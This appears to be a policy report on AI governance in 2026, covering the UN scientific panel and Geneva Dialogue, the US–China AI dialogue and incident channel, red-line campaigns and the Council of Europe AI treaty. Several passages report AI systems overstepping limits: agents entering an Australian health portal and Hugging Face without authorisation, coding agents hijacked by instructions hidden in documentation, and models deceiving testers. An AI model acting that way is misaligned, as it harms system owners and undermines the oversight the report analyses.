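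The panel found that AI brought benefits, but mostly where supporting conditions were already in place. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a network of clinics could treat those who needed it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later loss. Effects on jobs also vary. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish studies found almost no effect.

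### Safeguards and capabilities

The panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own models and largely decide which results governments see. Models now score almost perfectly on many public tests, but they may have memorised the answers. Methods for testing agents are underdeveloped, especially where several agents interact and may collude or conflict.

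The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report and, like it, warns that models can deceive testers or recognise a test. It goes further than the report on human oversight, which it says nobody has yet turned into a measurable requirement. Placing a person at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or whose results a computer cannot check. The warning applies to any pledge of human "involvement", including those on nuclear weapons.

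The evidence for the warning is stronger on capabilities than on safeguards. The panel has several measures of how fast capabilities are improving, but for safeguards it has examples of failure rather than a comparable measure. In one study, attackers hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read, such as documentation, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Such results show that current safeguards are inadequate. Whether the gap between capabilities and safeguards is widening, and how quickly, is more a matter of judgement.

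The panel describes three partial remedies: more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and tracking of systems after release. Tracking includes incident reporting, which the EU will require of companies that sell high-risk AI systems there. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep independent databases of incidents.

### How the panel handles uncertainty

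The AI panel has no standard scale for expressing probability, unlike the IPCC, whose climate reports use terms such as "very likely" with defined probability ranges. The panel's members say that poorly managed AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without estimating how likely that is. They list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how much AI helps people outside government make biological weapons, and whether AI rules work. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary commitments, but found little evidence of their effects. There is similarly little evidence about which international measures make AI safer.

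The members are also supposed to document scientific disagreement, but the report does not identify which findings some of them doubted. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", although its disclaimer describes a broad consensus and says no member need endorse every point.

The report has some inconsistencies that reflect its short schedule. In the summary, the panel says that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economy chapter gives a figure of roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for jobs in the United States. The numbers differ only slightly, but a minister quoting the summary could easily present an American estimate as a global one.

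At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work. The members did not keep strictly to this rule. On protecting users from harmful chatbots, they wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They also called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, which may be right, though a UN panel is not the most neutral judge of that.

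*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists an article in which Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argue that the report does not establish the panel's independence. The written membership rules are fairly strict, but the report's list of members gives only their countries, and the report has no section on conflicts of interest. Readers have to find out for themselves that Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce, two companies with an obvious interest in the subject. Publishing the disclosures that members already have to make would take almost no effort.

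The panel's ability to issue briefs between annual reports has already proved useful. In July the panel planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, the panel published its first brief, on loss of control, in September.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Its four themes were AI's opportunities and wider implications, the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that lack it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries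 and 4,200 participants, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. Two other large technology meetings took place in Geneva that week, which may have made it hard to count the Dialogue's attendees separately.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

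The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of AI's development and use.
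- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few governments would object to anything in the outline. It omits testing, risk thresholds and loss of control, although safety was one of the four themes and the panel had just delivered its warning. Governments' own priorities probably explain most of these omissions. A country without reliable electricity or local-language data has pressing reasons to put capacity first, and it has little influence over how a Californian company tests its models.

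The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for funding and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but the co-chairs' outline commits nobody to either. Governments also left the meeting without deciding how the Dialogue should relate to the AI summits, the testing network or the OECD. Coordination is a problem even inside the UN. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, 66 UN entities run 623 projects on AI capacity, and only 87 of these involve more than one entity.

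Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped that Geneva would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. But participants were more measured in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Several saw the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the debate abstract and the path forward unclear.

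The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and will inform that meeting. The General Assembly may then reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Resolution 79/325 provides for a Dialogue every year but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and some of the participants Tanner and colleagues heard thought it allowed only one more meeting. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to defend both bodies. The framework Guterres asked for in Bridgetown, with a one-year deadline, would be due during the same General Assembly session.

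### Two scientific reports

Governments now have two international reviews of the evidence on AI, and Bengio has a leading role in both.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Who writes it | More than 100 experts contributed in 2026, with writers whom the chair selects | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints |
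| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | All member states can nominate candidates and vote on the list |
| Content | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None, with some lapses |
| United States | Did not back the 2026 edition | Voted against the members, two of whom are American |

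Compared with the Safety Report, the UN panel gives governments more influence over its membership but possibly less over what it writes, because resolution 79/325 does not provide for governments to review the panel's drafts. Neither the panel's reports nor the Safety Report needs governments' approval.

The criticism that the two reports duplicate each other is strongest on the risks of the most advanced models. They share a leader, much of their evidence and the idea of an "evidence dilemma", so the second adds little independent confirmation of the first. Few specialists can review this research, and working on one report leaves them less time for the other.

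The overlap is much smaller elsewhere. The panel covers jobs, schools, farming, the environment and human rights, several of which the Safety Report narrowed or dropped in 2026. Its membership is also wider. Of the 37 countries with a member, 17 had no nominee of their own on the Safety Report's latest advisory panel. Among these are Russia, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. Five others belong to the EU, which had a seat. According to the panel, 118 countries, most of them poorer, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Their officials may be more willing to trust a review by people their own government helped appoint.

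Every state has a say, but not much influence in practice. Governments can nominate candidates, vote on a list and speak for a few minutes at the Dialogue. A broad membership also brings broader priorities, so frontier risks will probably get a smaller share of attention than they did at Bletchley. The panel still looks low-regret at its present size, because it binds nobody and costs little. The main, less obvious risk is that Britain or others might conclude that the UN now does this work and stop supporting the Safety Report, which had far more contributors than the panel. Governments would then lose the more detailed source on safety.

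### The American objection and China's organisation

The American government objects mainly to the UN's role. It argues that AI's benefits come from rapid adoption and economic growth, that each country should set its own rules, and that global governance would lead to centralised control of a critical technology. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House's science and technology office, spoke in Geneva about adoption, growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States took part only at working level. It does cooperate with partners it chooses, and in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

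The objection has some force, because in a body where every state has one vote, governments that censor their citizens have as much say as those that do not, and a majority that builds no advanced AI could vote to slow it down. But the panel only publishes reviews and the Dialogue only hosts discussions, so neither can control anyone's technology. American officials could answer that such bodies gain powers over time. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must seek common understandings among governments, and Guterres has already asked for a framework with independent oversight. That is a stronger reason to oppose particular powers when someone proposes them than to oppose an expert review panel, particularly one with two American members.

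China supports the UN process but is also building its own institution. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. Xi gave the opening address there, and Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

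Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Safety seems to be a secondary aim. A separate Chinese action plan released at the 2026 conference lists security governance as one of eight areas, alongside computing and open AI ecosystems. A Chinese state research academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. This overlaps with the work of the testing network, which China does not belong to.

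The organisation has reached the first stage of adoption, because an agreement exists. Chinese officials said in the summer that they were working faster to establish it, but it does not appear to have begun work by the end of 2026. If it does begin, its value for safety will depend on whether members use it to share test results and warnings about accidents, or mainly to spread Chinese technology.

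## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026

The Trump administration opposes a UN role in governing AI, but in 2026 it agreed to discuss AI's dangers directly with China. The two governments held a first dialogue in New York on 20 September. Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, they agreed to continue it and to create an incident channel. By late November they had not said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer a warning.

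### Why official talks lapsed

Under President Biden the two governments had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva, and issued the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Nothing official followed in 2025. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it took a "far more laissez-faire" approach and did not seem very interested.

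Sullivan was defending his own policy, but others described Washington similarly. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Many saw AI as a winner-takes-all race in which the safest course was to go faster.

Beijing also had doubts. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found the risk of losing control of AI rather abstract, because Chinese policy focuses on using AI in factories and other industries, while American companies race to build systems that can do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China chose this path and thinks its companies simply lack the computing power to compete at the frontier. The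 disagreement has some bearing on the channel, because a government that considers loss of control remote has little reason to staff a line for reporting it.

Experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai, where more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Officials needed such definitions ten months later, but there is no public evidence that they have used the experts' work.

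### What revived them

Alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model did much to change Washington's position. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that concern in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A senior American official said the White House wanted an AI channel with China like the ones the two countries already had on other subjects, but had not decided how formal it should be.

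Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Within days, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Misuse is an easier starting point than loss of control, because neither government has to admit that its own companies might be the source of the danger.

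Over the summer, AI agents entered several outside systems without permission, which gave the two governments an example of what they might need to warn each other about.

American sceptics had several reasons for caution. Washington had come to believe that past agreements with Beijing, on its entry into the World Trade Organization and on hacking, had put American companies at a disadvantage. China could again ask for concessions on the grounds that it was behind. In April the White House had also accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. These are reasonable objections to a deal that limits what American companies may build, but weaker ones to a warning line, which requires neither side to give up computing power and can be useful to a country that is ahead.

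### The first dialogue and the September agreement

The first dialogue was part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The agenda also included tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

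This arrangement has advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and report to leaders who want results. But they work on economics, and neither government has named any technical officials as participants. Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

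Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
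| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |

The two versions match unusually well for these governments, whose accounts of Geneva had little in common. The main difference is that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government kept "AI" in its English text. This is harmless as long as both treat the terms as synonyms. But many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel does not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

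The agreement places no limit on anyone's AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position. Xi called for AI that is "always under human control" during the visit, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both leaders could accept the channel despite their different emphases because it required so little of them.

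### What the agreement leaves open

Each government devoted one sentence to the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent spoke of swift notification of a "serious incident" but did not define the term.

Analysts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from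 deliberate attacks that use AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

A threshold based on harm would keep messages few enough for people to take each one seriously. But it would exclude near misses, which aviation and nuclear safety specialists use to find faults before they kill anyone. A threshold based on unauthorised access would include near misses, but companies and governments would have to decide how to treat the many trivial cases that agents may produce.

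Staffing is also unsettled, and it matters because earlier hotlines between the two countries failed when nobody answered. Triolo thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, though it has little money for extra work. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The staff would therefore need the skill to judge a technical report and the authority to contact their country's leader at any hour.

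The governments have not settled what a warning must contain either. A useful one would identify the affected system, give the times and network addresses involved, and confirm whether the developer had stopped the agent. It would not need to include the model or its training data. The difficult case is an agent that broke in through a previously unknown flaw, because a full warning would give the other government a technique it could use elsewhere. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

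Finally, governments can share only the incidents they know about. Triolo argued that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they could agree when to tell each other. The American rules are patchy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but state officials would not run a channel with Beijing. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but federal policy has otherwise stayed voluntary. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, which would probably include a break-in at a Chinese company but not necessarily a model misbehaving in its developer's own tests.

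### Eighty-four days in Australia

An incident in June 2026 shows why these gaps matter. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal that publishes health statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the agent entered non-public parts of the portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

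OpenAI learned of the entry at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told Australia 10 to 40 days after that. It was therefore unaware of the entry for more than half of the delay, and possibly for nearly nine-tenths of it.

If the portal had been Chinese and the channel had existed, the channel could not have shortened the first part of the delay, because Washington would have known no more than OpenAI did. Only better monitoring by the company could have done that. The channel alone would not have shortened the second part either, because it does not oblige companies to tell their own government. If American law had also required developers to report incidents within three days, and officials had needed one more day to call Beijing, the total delay would have been between 48 and 78 days instead of 84. Nearly all of that saving of 6 to 36 days would have come from the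 reporting rule.

The channel could also work in the other direction. If Chinese officials had noticed strange activity on the portal in June, they could have asked Washington about it, and Washington could have asked American developers to check their logs. That might have saved far more time than a faster report from OpenAI. But Chinese officials would have had to notice the intrusion and be willing to say so, which governments often avoid because it reveals what they can detect.

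Under Triolo's threshold, the Australian incident would have justified a warning. Under Chan's it probably would not, since the known harm was small.

A channel is more useful for preventing a mistaken response. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack, and he cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. Australia did not hear from OpenAI for 84 days. In that time, a Chinese security agency could have found such an intrusion, traced it to the United States and retaliated.

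A government can lie on the hotline and blame a spying operation on a runaway agent. The only protection the channel offers is details the other side can check, such as which files the agent opened and when. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is also more believable than an excuse that arrives afterwards, which is another reason to want early reporting.

Australia itself gains nothing from the arrangement, because the channel is bilateral. It and other countries still depend on the developer to tell them.

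### November: testing, chips and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of important decisions.

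An exchange on testing would partly make up for China's absence from the network of testing institutes. The United States expected one, but China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing among the subjects. The idea has some support in the Chinese press. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

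Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The interim rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The restriction covers computing power they rent in data centres outside China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore running the AI dialogue with China while helping to restrict China's access to AI computing power.

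Washington sees no contradiction in this. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing probably sees it differently, because export controls were its main complaint in Geneva. Still, the rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm, hour-long conversation, their third meeting of the year.

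Trump also told the other leaders at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. Yet on the same day Fox News reported him as saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which is also what his administration has told the UN. That position allows an incident channel but not common limits on AI.

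Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks from AI. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump also favoured cooperation on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that this account does not describe any specific safety mechanism. The main new claim about AI from the meeting came from Bessent and concerned human involvement in military decisions. Neither leader announced that the channel had opened.

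### Did the November exchange happen?

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Officials were meeting in person and online, within the trade consultations, to settle the agenda and participants. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and Abiri's commentary three days before the planned meeting still mentioned only a dialogue due that month.

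It is unconfirmed whether the two sides met on 27 November. Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen might fit the White House's loose wording, but neither government has described it as a session of the dialogue.

Other parts of the relationship moved faster and more visibly. The Board of Trade, which the two countries agreed to create in May, first met by video on 13 November. Its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the discussions the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it is easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and chip controls. Farm trade also has customs officials and product standards that long predate the talks, whereas an AI channel needs people and definitions that neither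 government has yet announced.

The dialogue has therefore reached the third stage of adoption, in use, based on a single confirmed session. The channel is still at the first stage. Both governments have agreed to it in writing, but by mid-November they had not announced an office, a procedure or a threshold, and there is no public record of a warning passing through it. Secrecy could explain some of this, since governments don't publish contact details for crisis lines, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing definition of an incident, which AI companies would need in order to report one.

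### A ceiling or a foundation

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some use in dialogue, because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead, which suggests that support in Washington could weaken if China caught up.

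Others emphasized what a modest start could lead to. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

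Nobody in either group expects limits on AI development soon or argues that the channel would do harm. They differ mainly over whether officials who get used to exchanging warnings will later agree to more. The evidence so far slightly favours McGuire, since the governments published no further details about the channel in the two months after they announced it. But two months is a short time, and the work Bresnick has in mind would happen mostly inside each country, where a reporting rule would be useful even if Beijing and Washington stopped talking.

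Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. Failing to extend it would put the AI dialogue at risk, because the two governments conduct the dialogue through the same trade consultations.

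## Why some measures took hold and others stalled

The United States and China have met at least once for their AI dialogue, but the incident channel they announced alongside it has no known office or procedure. Progress on other measures has been just as uneven. The table lists the measures that states or companies have agreed on since 2022 and the furthest stage each had reached by early December 2026.

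| Measure | Began | Parties | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | July 2022, November 2024 | France, UK and US; then China and US | Agreed |
| Texts on responsible military AI | February 2023 | 35 to about 60 states, depending on the text | Agreed |
| G7 code of conduct, with reports to the OECD | October 2023 | G7; 19 organisations reported in the first round | In use |
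| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Agreed |
| Government testing of new models | November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | In use |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (2026 edition) | In use |
| Company safety frameworks | May 2024 | 20 companies | Checked |
| Shared risk thresholds | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Agreed |
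| Network of testing institutes | May 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | In use |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Agreed |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | In use |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | In use |
| UN demand for human control of nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Agreed |
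| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Agreed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries | Agreed |
| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026 | China and US | In use |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | China and US | Agreed |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 18 leaders of states and governments, 11 AI leaders | Agreed |

The table leaves out the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which has no joint text, and the Bridgetown appeal, which only its hosts issued.

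Ten of the 18 measures have stayed at the first stage. None has stopped at the second, because each new body went on to produce something, if only a report or a meeting. Only the company frameworks have reached the fourth stage, because METR and others publish which companies have kept their promise to write one. Outsiders still mostly check the companies' documents rather than their conduct.

The eight measures that got past the first stage mainly produce information, such as test results and reviews of evidence. The frameworks also contained a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, and the leading companies weakened that part.

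### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French safety group CeSIA and another non-profit, The Future Society, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". This was more demanding than anything in the table. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It is stricter than a risk threshold, which a company may cross if its safeguards are good enough.

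By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed on to the campaign, including Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN scientific panel. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them. The Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, although in June 2026 it still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

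The campaign suggested pursuing red lines through the year's meetings. It wanted countries to endorse an initial set at the New Delhi summit in February, but the declaration they signed there does not contain the word "risk". It wanted the UN scientific panel to publish a brief on red lines that could be verified, but the panel is not allowed to prescribe policies, and its first brief was about loss of control in general. The Global Dialogue in Geneva was then supposed to adopt an agreed list, but its co-chairs' outline omitted even thresholds. Finally, the campaign wanted the General Assembly to pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers to open them, by the end of December. There was no sign of either by early December.

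The campaign's own account is more hopeful. The campaign had met diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops. Participants at every workshop named the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence that people agree on the subjects, although those who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having them. Deciding where each line falls is harder. Of the six areas, children's safety has probably advanced furthest among powerful governments. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders agreed in 2026 on coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material, while incident sharing was only discussed.

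The campaign also says China and the United States have already accepted a ban on delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. That overstates what they accepted, because in Lima the two presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The closest thing to a response came a year after the campaign began. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. But the call defines no thresholds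 and is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

Outside checks on states' promises have made even less progress. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked the Human Rights Council for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Nobody keeps the kind of simple records on governments that METR keeps on companies. Red lines campaigners think the network of testing institutes could help to verify compliance, but the network does not report whether its members follow its guidance.

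### A treaty that four more parties must ratify

Nearly everything in the table is non-binding. By contrast, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

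The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members as signatories, though France, Germany and Italy appear only through the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so by late October.

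Five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. According to a Council of Europe release, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in the last days of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature.

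Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business paper, reports an explanation by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government gains a reputation for supporting human rights when it signs, but faces few burdens until it ratifies. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules. It would also start the work of a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it. Governments may hesitate to accept this scrutiny while their competitors do not. The EU could move first because it already had its AI Act, through which it will apply most of the convention.

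Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, even before ratifying it. This obligation is stronger than what the Bletchley signatories accepted, but much weaker than a duty to test a model.

Two exemptions mainly determine how far the Council of Europe's AI convention would address frontier risks. The convention excludes AI for national security, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, so it does not cover military systems. It also lets each party decide how to treat private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. A party can apply the convention's principles to them directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national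 security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of companies to the organisation in which states negotiated the text.

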